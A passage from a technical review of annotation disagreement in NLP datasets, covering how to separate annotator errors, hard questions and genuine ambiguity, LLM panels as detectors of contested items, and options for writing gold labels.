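In other data, both explanations fit. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) examines 2,100 decisions in which three trained annotators scored conversations against a rubric. All three agreed on 90%. The split decisions took almost a standard deviation longer, after adjusting for each annotator's usual speed. The paper treats the splits as ambiguity, but people also slow down on hard questions that have one answer. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a shared task on story similarity, is more cautious. It notes that items on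 which few systems match the human label may be annotation errors or may simply be hard to classify.

Nakamura and colleagues do have some evidence that ambiguity causes disagreement. Five political scientists with expertise in two of the topics labelled 20 texts per topic, half that the models disagreed on least and half that they disagreed on most. The specialists agreed 93% of the time on the low-disagreement texts and 60% on the high-disagreement texts, the same rates as the three doctoral students. If missing knowledge had caused the disagreement, the specialists should have agreed more than the students. Agreement also rose among both people and the more capable models after the researchers rewrote one task's unclear instructions.

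This evidence is limited because five specialists labelled only 40 texts in total, and specialists can bring their own definitions to a task. The researchers also tested whether six general features of the texts, such as length and rare vocabulary, predicted disagreement among the coders. Only length had a clear association, which is consistent with slips and fatigue as well as ambiguity.

The same problem affects attempts to split a model's errors by cause. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) uses a small human labelling test to estimate how much error comes from ambiguity in the task, and treats the rest as random error specific to the model. If hard questions divide the people in the test, the estimate will overstate ambiguity. The remaining errors aren't all random, as the shared bias towards "contradiction" shows. Separating hard items from ambiguous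 ones requires other evidence, such as whether people keep a minority label after they see the argument against it.

### How many mistakes contested items explain

Khan and Misri (November 2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, found a much smaller role for disputed labels. They trained a small classifier to answer questions such as which department should handle a customer's message. A language model had written the messages and their gold labels. A second language model, from a different family, then labelled the 1,065 test items and disagreed with the gold label on 37.

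The classifier was wrong on 39.9% of those 37 disputed items and 12.2% of the other 1,028, so its error rate was more than three times as high on disputed items. But because so few items were disputed, they accounted for only about 15 of its roughly 140 errors, or 11%. In the other 89%, both labelling models agreed on an answer that the classifier missed.

These results look very different from those on the political texts, but the error rates are similar. With *c* as the share of items that are contested, *e*₁ as the mismatch rate on them and *e*₂ as the rate on the rest, the share of mismatches on contested items is

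*c e*₁ / (*c e*₁ + (1 − *c*) *e*₂)

The next table applies this to both studies, using the corrected rates for the political texts and the coders' majority as the gold label.

| Data | Items contested | Mismatch rate on contested items | Mismatch rate on other items | Share of mismatches on contested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political texts, higher reliability | 19% | 34% | 7% | 55% |
| Political texts, lower reliability | 37% | 35% | 10% | 68% |
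| Customer messages and similar items | 3.5% | 40% | 12% | 11% |

In every row, mismatches are three to five times as common on contested items as on uncontested ones. The last column varies mainly because the share of contested items varies. If 37% of Khan and Misri's items had been contested and the error rates had stayed the same, contested items would account for about 66% of the mistakes, close to the 68% in the lower-reliability political tasks.

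Khan and Misri's 3.5% is low partly because of how they built the data. Before splitting it into training and test sets, they had the language model that wrote each message label it without seeing the intended answer, and they dropped any message where the model's label differed from the intended one. This probably removed many ambiguous items. "Disputed" here means that two language models differ, since no person labelled anything, and people might dispute other items. The 39.9% is also imprecise because there are only 37 disputed items.

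*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) individually reviews 46 items on which GPT-4o, o3-mini or both differed from the original annotators. For both models, most of the mismatches were the model's mistake, but a significant portion were annotator errors, and in a few cases the models and the annotators were both wrong. The review covered only mismatches, so it could not count gold labels that were wrong in the same way as the models.

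A team therefore cannot reuse a figure like 11% or 68% from another dataset. It needs to estimate how many of its own items are contested, using the two-stage labelling described earlier, and to measure mismatch rates separately on contested and uncontested items.

### Disagreement between models as a detector

Since models disagree more on texts that divide people, a panel of models might find contested items much more cheaply than a first round of human labelling. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using such a panel to choose which texts people should review. The drop in specialists' agreement from 93% to 60% supports this, though the comparison covers only the texts at the two extremes.

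The models need to come from different developers. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that labels varied little when a model imitated individual experts, and much more when the models came from different developers. With three such models and 825 expert-labelled utterances, accuracy fell as the models' disagreement rose. Disagreement is therefore useful for finding likely mismatches with the expert labels, but it doesn't show whether people would dispute those items.

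A single model detects disputed texts less reliably. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open models ten times on each text with random sampling switched on and recorded whether the label ever changed. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label on 41% of the texts the coders disagreed on and 11% of the others. Four of the seven models showed no clear difference. Qwen2.5-14B did show one, but it changed its label on only 6% of the disputed texts. A model's stated or measured uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports a rank correlation between model entropy and human entropy of only 0.20 to 0.24 for four general-purpose models, compared with 0.47 for a smaller model trained on the task.

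Adding more models helps less than expected because their errors overlap. The average correlation between the errors of Kohli's nine models on MNLI was 0.391. Under a standard formula for correlated votes, the nine are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, and no number of similar models could exceed about 2.6. The nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, so checking only for disagreement between the models would miss all 29 errors.

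*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* gives an estimate closer to what a detector needs, because it compares the models' votes with the full human label distribution. On the MNLI, SNLI and αNLI parts of ChaosNLI, the votes of 32 models matched that distribution about as closely as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human labels per item would, respectively. So few labels are weak evidence of how much people disagree on an item, since the entropy of three human labels correlates only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100.

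In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) tested whether language models could replace the people who check the labels on *minimal pairs*. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, where one is supposed to be acceptable and the other unacceptable. They used 348 English pairs with about 20 human judgments each and 1,693 Quebec French pairs with 12 each. Three recent models each chose the better sentence in every pair, a method called *forced choice*. A pair counted as flagged if the model chose the sentence labelled unacceptable.

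On the English set, the models failed to flag most of the labels with weak human support. For 50 pairs, fewer than 75% of the judges agreed with the intended label. The forced-choice models flagged 5% to 14% of these pairs, while a single human judge flagged 34%. On the 19 pairs where at most half of the judges agreed with the label, the models flagged 9% to 20% and a single judge flagged 47%. A majority vote of the three models did no better, at 8% and 11%. In one pair that no model flagged, the label marks "James is pleasant to flee from" as acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" as unacceptable, but half of the judges preferred the second sentence.

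Overall agreement alone would not have shown this failure. The forced-choice models matched the human majority on 94% to 95% of the English pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But only 5.5% of the labels lacked majority support, so a checker that accepted every label would also score about 94%.

The models did better in French, where they caught 38% to 46% of the labels without majority support, compared with 50% for one judge. When the models rated each sentence separately instead of choosing between the two, they caught more of these labels in both languages but raised many more false alarms. With separate ratings, they flagged 5% to 23% of the pairs whose label had the support of at least three quarters of the judges, depending on the model and language.

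When Tang and Qu gave the pairs to ten other language models, the models did worse on the false alarms. Among pairs whose label most judges supported, accuracy was 18.9 points lower on those that the main rating-based checker had flagged than on the rest. A repeat in Dutch, with the method fixed in advance, gave a difference of 13.4 points. Deleting flagged items from a gold set would therefore remove many that people find clear but models get wrong, making a team's weak model look more accurate than it is.

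These results conflict less with those on political texts than they seem to. Nakamura and colleagues compared average disagreement between two groups of texts, and those averages can differ a lot even if many contested texts show no disagreement. Tang and Qu counted how many weakly supported labels the models caught. Their panel flagged a pair only if most models rejected the label, and flagging every pair that split the models would have caught more. The 19 English pairs without majority support are also too few for a precise estimate.

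A panel can still help decide which items people review first, provided the team also estimates how many contested items it misses. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 items are contested, and that the panel flags 40% of these and 5% of the clear items. It flags 400 contested and 450 clear items, so more than half of the flagged items are clear, and 600 contested items remain among the 9,150 unflagged ones. If several people label each item in a random sample of 500 unflagged items, they should find about 33 contested ones. Scaling up to all 9,150 gives an estimate of roughly 600 missed items, plus or minus about 200.

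## Telling annotation errors and hard questions from valid disagreement

A minority label on a contested item may be a slip, a defensible reading, or the wrong answer to a hard question. To tell these apart, a team needs to know why annotators chose their labels, whether they still accept those reasons later, and whether extra help leads them to agree.

### Two rounds of annotation

For the VARIERR dataset, Weber-Genzel and colleagues took 500 items at random from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI and gave them to four annotators, who were the paper's first author and master's students in computational linguistics. The procedure works as follows:

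1. In the labelling round, each annotator works alone, gives the item one or more labels and writes a one-sentence explanation for each label. Annotators can also answer "I don't know".
2. In the review round, at least a month later, the same four people see every explanation for the item without names, including their own. For each one, they say whether it makes sense for its label (yes, no or don't know).
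3. A label counts as an error on that item if nobody who gave it says yes to their own explanation for it. If even one of them still does, the label stays.

The four annotators wrote 1,933 explanations and made 7,732 judgments, four for each explanation. Each annotator spent about 26 hours labelling and 15 hours reviewing, or about 20 minutes per item across all four. A team could do this much work for a gold set of a few hundred items, but not for a whole training set.

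In the earlier newspaper item, preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Annotator | Explanation, shortened | Own verdict later | Verdicts of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 4 | $5 for a piece of newspaper | No | No, no, no |
| Neutral | 1 | The text says how low the price may be, not how high | Yes | Yes, yes, yes |
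| Neutral | 3 | The text gives no maximum price | Yes | Yes, yes, yes |
| Contradiction | 2 | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | No | No, yes, yes |

Entailment and contradiction each had one supporting annotator, who then withdrew that support, so both labels are errors and only neutral remains. If a majority of the other annotators decided instead, contradiction would also remain, because two of the three accepted the explanation for it. Here, the judgment of the annotator who wrote the explanation gives the better result.

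### How many labels survived

| Labels counted | Explanations | Distinct item–label pairs | Labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those whose own author still accepts them | 1,712 | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those that most of the other three accept | 1,601 | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

If two annotators label an item neutral, there are two explanations but one item–label pair. Under the VARIERR rule, 749 of the 878 pairs are kept and the other 129 (15%) are errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that annotators identified errors on 188 of the 500 items. These must be items with at least one explanation that its author no longer accepted, because 129 erroneous labels can't lie on more than 129 items. Such an item may keep all its labels. On an item about Jesuits in Asia, all four annotators chose contradiction and one later answered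 "don't know" about their own explanation, but the label stayed because the others still accepted theirs.

With the errors removed, items still have 1.50 labels on average, so much of the disagreement was not error by this definition. Neither that figure nor the 15% applies to NLI in general, because annotators had already disagreed on ChaosNLI's MNLI items.

Annotators withdrew about a fifth of their entailment labels and a quarter of their contradiction labels, but only 6% of their neutral ones. Neutral is easy to defend because nearly every premise leaves out some information. The other annotators were harder to convince than the person who wrote the explanation. Of the 153 neutral explanations that either the writer or the other annotators rejected, 92 were rejected only by the other annotators.

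### Can software find the same errors?

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether automatic methods could replace the review round. Each method ranked the 878 item–label pairs from most to least suspicious. *Average precision* measures how close the errors are to the top of the ranking. A ranking that puts every error above every correct label scores 100, and a random order scores about 14.7, the percentage of pairs that are errors.

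| Ranking method | Average precision | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5, reading the explanations | 17.6 | 21 |
| Training dynamics | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4, reading the explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| Votes of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators | 32.5 | 35 |
| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8 | 42 |
| Number of "yes" judgments from the other annotators | 46.5 | 47 |
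| Votes of the four, with ties broken by training dynamics | 50.4 | not given |

The training-dynamics method trains a small model on all the labels and tracks the probability it gives each one during training. Labels whose probability stays low may be errors.

The high scores for vote counts come partly from the definition of an error. A label backed by one annotator counts as an error if that annotator withdraws their explanation, but a label backed by four counts as an error only if all four do. Annotators withdrew 11% of their explanations. If they did so independently, 11% of labels with one backer would be errors, but only about 1% of those with two. Counting backers therefore finds many errors without judging whether the explanations are good. It won't help with data that has only one label per item.

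GPT-4's top 100 labels included 46 errors, nearly as many as the top 100 from the colleagues' judgments. But at least 43 others were valid labels from ambiguous items, meaning items with several surviving labels. Deleting all 100 would have removed these too, so rankings like this are useful for deciding which labels to review but not which to delete.

In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tried to replace the people in both rounds with four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Given an item and a label, a model wrote every distinct explanation it could find for that label, then scored each one from 0 to 1. They counted a label as an error if all its explanations scored below a threshold.

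The models could leave a label unexplained, but three of the four generated explanations for all three labels on every item. They also gave high scores to explanations rated one at a time, averaging 0.71 to 0.85. Scores fell when a model was given the competing explanations together, which suggests that anyone using a model as a reviewer should include the alternatives. The best set-up used the 70-billion-parameter Llama and reached an average precision of 26.8, higher than training dynamics but lower than GPT-4's 31.3. GPT-4 had the advantage of being given explanations written by the people who assigned the labels. All of these models are several generations old, and given the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, current ones would probably do better.

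Zuo and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the cleaned data and compared their predictions with ChaosNLI's 100 votes on other items. They used the F1 score, which measures how often the top label is right, and KL divergence, which is zero when two label distributions match and grows as they differ more. The table gives the results for one classifier, BERT.

| Training labels | F1 (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) |
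|---|---|---|
| Human labels, no errors removed | 0.584 | 0.170 |
| Human labels, minus errors the annotators identified | 0.550 | 0.251 |
| Human labels, minus errors EVADE identified | 0.586–0.642 | 0.170–0.246 |
| All three labels on every item, equally weighted | 0.450 | 0.118 |

Removing the errors that people had identified made both scores worse, while removing those that EVADE had identified raised F1. This is weak evidence that the models found errors better than people did, though Zuo and colleagues take it as a sign of the models' value for finding errors. The classifiers were supposed to match crowd votes, which include the crowd's mistakes. The table's last row, in which the labels carry no information about any item, has the best KL divergence. That measure penalizes overconfidence heavily, so even correctly removing one of two labels can worsen the score by turning an even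 split into certainty.

### When annotators defend a mistake or give way

Under the VARIERR definition, whether a label counts as an error depends on whether the annotators who chose it still support it later. This can misclassify labels, because annotators may stand by a bad reason or abandon a good one.

In one item, someone steps across a threshold as Tommy brings a picture down with terrific force on "his head". The hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his own head. Three annotators chose entailment, reasoning that the picture hit Tommy, and all three stood by this in the review round. It seems likelier that Tommy hit a man coming through the door, and one of the three raised this possibility in a separate explanation for neutral. The entailment label passed review either because the pronoun is ambiguous or because all three misread the sentence.

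In another item, the premise is that students of human misery can "savor" its sadness, and the hypothesis is that they will be delighted. One annotator first chose neutral because the text doesn't make this clear. In the review round, the same annotator rejected that explanation and accepted a colleague's argument that savouring implies delight. The annotator may have corrected a mistake, or may have given way to a confident argument about a vague word. The neutral label would have been counted as an error if somebody else had not also chosen it.

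Hiding names reduces social pressure, but annotators can still see how many explanations support each label. A team could ask annotators to judge their own explanations before and after reading the others. Withdrawing an explanation before reading the others suggests that the annotator made a slip. If an annotator withdraws it only afterwards, the team needs to examine the case more closely, because another argument may have helped the annotator notice a misreading or merely been persuasive.

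The error count also depends heavily on who the annotators are. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* estimates that a typical VARIERR annotator rejects their own explanation about 7% of the time. Converted to percentages, its estimate of how much annotators vary gives a rate of about 2% for an annotator one standard deviation below typical and 21% for an annotator one standard deviation above. The same calculation across items gives only 7% to 8%. Annotators with high rates may make more mistakes or may just be quicker to admit them, and these data don't show which. The estimates are rough because there were only four annotators.

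People also vary in how strictly they judge others. The average explanation had about a 90% chance of acceptance, but this works out at 76% with a judge one standard deviation stricter than average and 97% with a judge one standard deviation more lenient. The explanation's writer made little difference overall, though some pairs of annotators accepted each other's reasoning more than other pairs did. To measure strictness, a team could mix in some explanations it knows to be wrong and some it knows to be sound, much as ChaosNLI mixed in check items.

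The reanalysis also found that the odds of annotators rejecting their own explanations were about a third lower on ambiguous items. It suggests that people found their own decisions on these items coherent even when others disagreed. That may be true, but some of the association comes from how the reanalysis defines ambiguity. It counts an item as ambiguous when annotators accepted explanations for more than one label, and each rejection makes that less likely.

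*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found stable habits in the same four annotators. A classifier given one label and its explanation identified the right annotator 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 96.4% when it used averages over 50 annotations. Part of this accuracy comes from writing style, since features such as explanation length and use of modal words were enough to reach 50.2%. But the annotators also differed in how often they chose each label.

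Annotators' stable habits show that their disagreement isn't all momentary slips, but it may still be invalid. Someone who thinks "contradiction" covers anything the premise doesn't mention will apply that rule to every item and defend it a month later. The team should correct the annotator's understanding of the label and collect the affected labels again, because dropping the label on one item would leave the same mistake in the others.

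### Careless annotators and groups that consistently differ

Some minority groups consistently read items differently from the majority. Standard aggregation methods, such as MACE, estimate a single true label per item along with each annotator's reliability, so members of these groups look unreliable if they often disagree with the consensus.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) instead lets each group have its own true label for each item. Every annotator has a competence score, the probability that they pay attention to a given item. An annotator who is paying attention gives their group's label, and otherwise guesses according to their own habits. The model estimates the labels and competence scores together. If older annotators regularly call a message rude that younger ones call polite, the older annotators' agreement with each other supports a separate label for their group. An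 annotator who often disagrees with their own group gets a low competence score.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated labels from 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group. The correlation between estimated and true competence was 0.81 for NUTMEG and 0.58 for MACE. The simulation favoured NUTMEG because the annotators' behaviour matched its assumptions exactly. On real data, with annotators grouped by gender, age, race or education, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels were better at predicting each group's judgments of politeness. There was no significant difference for offensiveness.

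The method needs enough labels from each group. In a further simulation, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a minority that made up 30% of annotators, but a 10% minority would have needed more than 15. With five randomly chosen annotators per item, 59% of items (0.9⁵) get no labels from a 10% minority. Deliberately recruiting from each group is much cheaper than adding more random annotators.

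NUTMEG assumes that attentive members of a group agree, so it treats valid disagreement within a group as carelessness. On the parachute item, which split annotators 50 to 50, it could preserve both answers only if the split followed the groups. The method suits NLI less well than tasks where background plausibly affects the answer, such as judging politeness. But a consistent difference between groups doesn't prove that both answers are valid. If a team grouped people by education on the health questions described earlier, a misconception common among the less educated could become that group's "true" label.

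### Testing whether a question is hard or ambiguous

Explanations and group labels are not enough to identify hard questions. People who wrongly answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem can explain their answer, stand by it and agree with many others. A more direct test is to give annotators something they may have lacked and see whether their answers converge.

| What to change | What it suggests if answers come together |
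|---|---|
| Time: no deadline, shorter sessions, a second look | Haste, fatigue or misreading caused the split |
| Expertise: specialists label the item | Some annotators lacked the knowledge |
| Information: a missing fact, or the best argument for each answer | People lacked a fact or missed a step |
| Rule: clearer instructions with examples | The old instructions left a gap |

If more time, expertise or information leads people to agree on an answer they can justify, the item was hard but has one answer, and the other labels were errors. Agreement that comes from a clearer rule doesn't show that the earlier labels were wrong. Telling annotators that both boat sentences describe the same event would make them agree on "contradiction", but "neutral" was defensible before the rule changed. The team should relabel such items without counting the old labels as mistakes.

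To run the test, a team should randomly assign new annotators to the original conditions or to one of the changes. Without a group working under the original conditions, ordinary variation between samples could look like an effect of the change. The annotators should answer alone, because people who discuss an item may agree just to settle the matter. With 20 labels in each condition, a team can detect a shift from a 12–8 split to an 18–2 split on a single item. Smaller changes will show up only in an average over many items.

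Two studies described earlier applied parts of this test. Expertise did not increase agreement on Nakamura and colleagues' political texts or on Elazar and colleagues' sentences with an unstated action, but clearer instructions did on one of the political tasks.

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, two education graduate students labelled 40 items in each of four tasks, in batches of 20 with no time limit. They first completed a tutorial and had the same written instructions as the language models. Agreement between them (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.87 for classifying learning objectives, 0.71 for teaching moves, 0.63 for how far a teacher builds on a student's remark, and 0.60 for the grammar of learners' sentences. Haste is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement on the last two tasks. The study had no comparison group working under time pressure,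 so it can't show how much the extra time helped.

The study then divides a model's error rate between the task and the model, separately for near misses on the scale and for larger errors. If *h* is the human error rate and *m* is the model's, *hm*/(*h* + *m*) is attributed to the task and the rest to the model. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, the part attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point on each task, and nearly all the improvement came from the part attributed to the model. The study presents this as support for the method.

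But the formula would often produce this result whatever caused the errors. Suppose people are wrong on 10% of items and a model improves from 40% wrong to 30%. The errors attributed to the task fall from 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 8% to 0.1 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 7.5%, while those attributed to the model fall from 32% to 22.5%. The calculation uses only overall error rates, so it would give the same answer if people and the model never erred on the same item. To find out whether a particular mismatch comes from a hard or ambiguous item, a team still has to test that item.

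If nothing gets people to agree on a label, the item may be ambiguous, or it may be a question that even experts can't answer. The case for ambiguity is stronger if someone can state the two readings and show that the labelling rule allows both.

### Counting errors and ambiguities separately in two logic datasets

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition. FOLIO and MALLS are datasets that pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, which expresses statements using symbols for objects, properties and relations. A sentence counts as ambiguous if, with the meanings of the symbols fixed, at least two non-equivalent formulas are defensible. Brunello and colleagues judged separately whether the dataset's own formula was wrong.

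Two reviewers with training in logic checked the 275 instances in FOLIO's validation set and the first 100 in MALLS's test set. For comparison, they checked 213 instances from GGC, a collection of student answers that instructors had already validated with an automatic tool.

| | FOLIO | MALLS | GGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula, clear sentence | 80 (29%) | 23 (23%) | 0 |
| Wrong formula, ambiguous sentence | 37 (13%) | 19 (19%) | 0 |
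| Acceptable formula, ambiguous sentence | 12 (4%) | 32 (32%) | 18 (8%) |
| Acceptable formula, clear sentence | 146 (53%) | 26 (26%) | 195 (92%) |

An ambiguous sentence can still have a wrong gold label if the formula fits none of its defensible readings. In FOLIO, 76% of the ambiguous instances had a wrong formula, compared with 35% of the clear ones. In MALLS, wrong formulas were somewhat more common on clear sentences. If the reviewers had given each instance a single verdict of "error" or "ambiguous", they would have missed this difference and misclassified the 56 instances that were both.

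FOLIO's error rate is high partly because 73 of the 275 instances are stories averaging about six sentences, and one wrong formula makes the whole story count as an error. On the other hand, the reviewers accepted choices that were unusual but consistent, such as using the symbol for a single object to represent "school events" in general.

The ambiguity counts are less certain than the error counts. Before discussion, the reviewers disagreed about whether FOLIO's formula was correct on about 25 instances (9.1%), compared with a final count of 117 wrong formulas. They disagreed about ambiguity on about 28 instances (10.2%), compared with a final count of 49. They settled these cases by discussion, so some final verdicts may reflect one reviewer giving way.

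Labels for logic problems can also be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. FOLIO labels each conclusion true, false or unknown given its story, and an automatic solver can work out the label from the logical formulas. With the original formulas, the solver's answer differed from the label 18% of the time, mostly because the formulas were wrong. After review, Brunello and colleagues changed the labels of 17 of the 202 conclusions. Automatic checkers can likewise settle some mismatches in tasks such as chess or code with tests, without another round of votes.

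The language model Gemma 4 31B matched 50.9% of FOLIO's original formulas and 74.2% of the corrected ones. Some of this gain in measured accuracy may come from the clearer symbol definitions that the model received with the corrected version.

Brunello and colleagues then simulated a way to reduce how much a reviewer has to check. A model judged each formula correct, incorrect or uncertain and proposed a replacement for those it didn't accept. A simulated reviewer who never made mistakes then checked the uncertain cases first, followed by the incorrect ones. With Gemma as the model, the reviewer had to check about 20% of FOLIO's instances before 90% of its formulas were correct, compared with 76% when checking the original dataset in random order. For MALLS, the share fell from 76% to 5%. But much of the reduction for MALLS came from the model writing better formulas. When it wrote them all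 from scratch and the reviewer checked them in random order, the share was already down to 29%. The approach also depends on the model rarely rejecting correct formulas. Gemma rejected only about 3% of those in FOLIO, but this may not hold for other models or data, so Brunello and colleagues advise testing the approach on a small sample first.

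## Writing gold labels for items with no single answer

Some items still have more than one defensible label after a team has removed annotation errors and settled the hard questions. How to write their gold labels depends on whether the labels are meant to apply a rule or report what people think.

### One rule or a record of opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) calls these aims prescriptive and descriptive. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies the same rule, so that a model trained on the labels learns to apply it consistently. In descriptive annotation, people give their own judgments, as in a survey. Röttger et al. argue that a dataset's creators should choose one aim explicitly, because data that mix the two have no clear use. SNLI has this problem. Its annotators were asked what is definitely true, which sounds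 like a rule, but they had to decide for themselves how much a sensible reader may assume.

The case for the prescriptive aim is that a weak label can only be wrong by some standard. If two annotators disagree under a stated rule, either one misapplied it or the rule has a gap, and a team can fix either problem. Nakamura and colleagues argue that developing clear rules matters more than choosing between human and model annotators. But a rule can be easy to apply and still measure the wrong thing. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, give the example of a rule that counts a comment as derogatory if it contains a word from a fixed list. Annotators would agree almost perfectly, but if the list were bad, their labels would reveal little about which comments are derogatory.

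Writing a rule can also mean taking sides. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) discusses a principle that asks for AI outputs to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who makes this principle more precise has to decide whose understanding of those words counts.

Defenders of the descriptive aim argue that disagreement is useful information. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) summarises *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) as tracing disagreement to the content of the item, the guidelines and the annotators. On this view, a split vote can reveal an unclear sentence or rule that a single label would hide. Plank argues that data, training and evaluation should all take this variation into account.

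The main objection to a descriptive record is that it reflects the judgements of whoever happened to do the labelling, including their mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues point out that using a label distribution as the target assumes that the annotators resemble the model's eventual users and make no rating errors. A label can also be popular without being defensible, as the near-unanimous vote on the hospital-beds item illustrates.

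The prescriptive aim is the better default for checking a weak model's labels in tasks like NLI or chess, because the team wants to know whether those labels are right. The descriptive aim suits questions about people's reactions, such as whether readers find a message offensive. A 60/40 split among annotators applying a rule suggests that the rule is unfinished or the item is ambiguous, whereas in a survey of reactions the split is what the team set out to measure.

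### What each option records

The table lists the options in the order a team should try them. Its example is the parachute pair ("falling to safety"), on which annotators split 50-50 between entailment and neutral.

| Option | Gold label for the parachute pair | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the rule and relabel | Neutral, if the new rule requires proof of a safe landing | That readers split under the old rule |
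| Keep the majority label | Entailment or neutral, chosen by a tie-break | The split |
| Record the distribution | 0.5 entailment, 0.5 neutral | Whether each annotator saw one answer or two |
| Record the acceptable set | {entailment, neutral} | How many people favour each |
| Keep separate labels for groups | One label per group, if the split follows groups | Disagreement within a group |
| Mark as ambiguous, or remove | A flag, or nothing | Which answers are acceptable |

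Nie and colleagues paid about 5 cents a label. At that rate, collecting 20 new labels on each of 300 contested items under a clearer rule costs about $300. Estimating a distribution from 100 labels per item costs about $1,500. For a gold set this size, the skilled time needed to write the rule and review difficult items will probably cost more than the labels.

### Clarify the rule and relabel

A gap in the rule affects every item of the same kind, and the other formats would preserve its effects, so clarifying the rule comes first. To do this well, a team needs to know what rule its annotators are actually following. It could ask them, but explanations take time to collect, and people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision.

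Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's rule from their labels. They used DICES, in which 123 people each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. A language model marked which concepts each conversation contained, such as a false claim presented as true or the chatbot changing the subject. For each annotator, they fitted a short list of concept combinations that predicted an "unsafe" label, and compared it with a list fitted to safety experts' gold labels. Combinations found only in the annotator's list show where that person's judgments differ from the experts'.

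Some annotators misunderstood the task. They were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but they labelled conversations unsafe because of what the user had written. This calls for better training and checks on annotators' work.

Other differences came from gaps in the policy. Some annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Others objected to friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which could encourage the user to continue. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover either case. A team could settle both by adding a sentence to the policy and relabelling the affected items.

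To test the method, the researchers told a language model to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted rules recovered the difference. Rules fitted to one person's 350 labels can still pick up coincidences, so a team should read the conversations behind a rule before changing its policy. The examples also don't show how common each kind of disagreement is.

Nakamura and colleagues measured how much a clearer rule can help. For one of their 14 tasks, deciding whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics, they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. The same three researchers and 13 models then relabelled the same 100 texts.

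Krippendorff's alpha among the three rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the researchers, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the weaker models, did worse with the new instructions, perhaps because these were more complex.

Converting alpha into a number of texts shows how much disagreement remained. Under the old instructions, pairs of researchers agreed on 64% of texts on average. When three people split on a yes-or-no label, one of the three pairs still agrees, so the researchers must have split on 54 of the 100 texts (1 − ⅔ × 0.54 = 0.64). If the balance of "yes" and "no" labels stayed about the same, an alpha of 0.64 under the new instructions means that pairs agreed on about 82% of texts and the researchers split on about 26. The new instructions would then have removed about half of the splits,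 leaving about a quarter of the texts in need of another solution.

The experiment covers only one task, and the three researchers had written the new instructions and already labelled the texts. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a shared understanding that isn't in the instructions. But most of the recent models, which had only the written instructions, also agreed more with the researchers, so the new wording probably explains much of the improvement. A team repeating the test should use new texts and annotators who didn't help write the instructions.

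A weak labeller may have the same trouble as the two weaker models, so a team can check on a small sample whether its labeller does better with a shorter version of the rule. The gold labels should follow the full rule either way.

Nakamura and colleagues advise revising the instructions until making them clearer no longer resolves disagreements. They warn against going further and forcing texts into a category, for example by labelling every unclear text "no". This would raise agreement, but the labels might no longer measure what the team intended.

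Whether a clearer rule can help depends on why the item has several answers. Guerdan and colleagues separate *vague* tasks, which don't define the boundary between answers, from *ambiguous* ones, which lack the information needed to choose one interpretation. Suppose annotators are asked whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read it as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may know the word as a wartime slur. A stricter definition of "derogatory" wouldn't settle this, but knowing the speaker and the audience might.

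In other cases, a rule can settle what looks like ambiguity in the text. In an example from Jayaweera and Dorr, the premise says that an organisation hopes to bring on another 25 or 35 people when a new building opens, and the hypothesis says that there is already a waiting list. Some readers infer a waiting list and choose entailment, while others choose neutral. Jayaweera and Dorr attribute the split to the language and treat it as real variation in interpretation. But if annotators must judge what is definitely true, only neutral is defensible. Jayaweera and Dorr are right that unclear guidelines are easier to fix than unclear sentences, but a rule about how much readers may assume would resolve many of their examples too.

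### Keep the majority label or the full distribution

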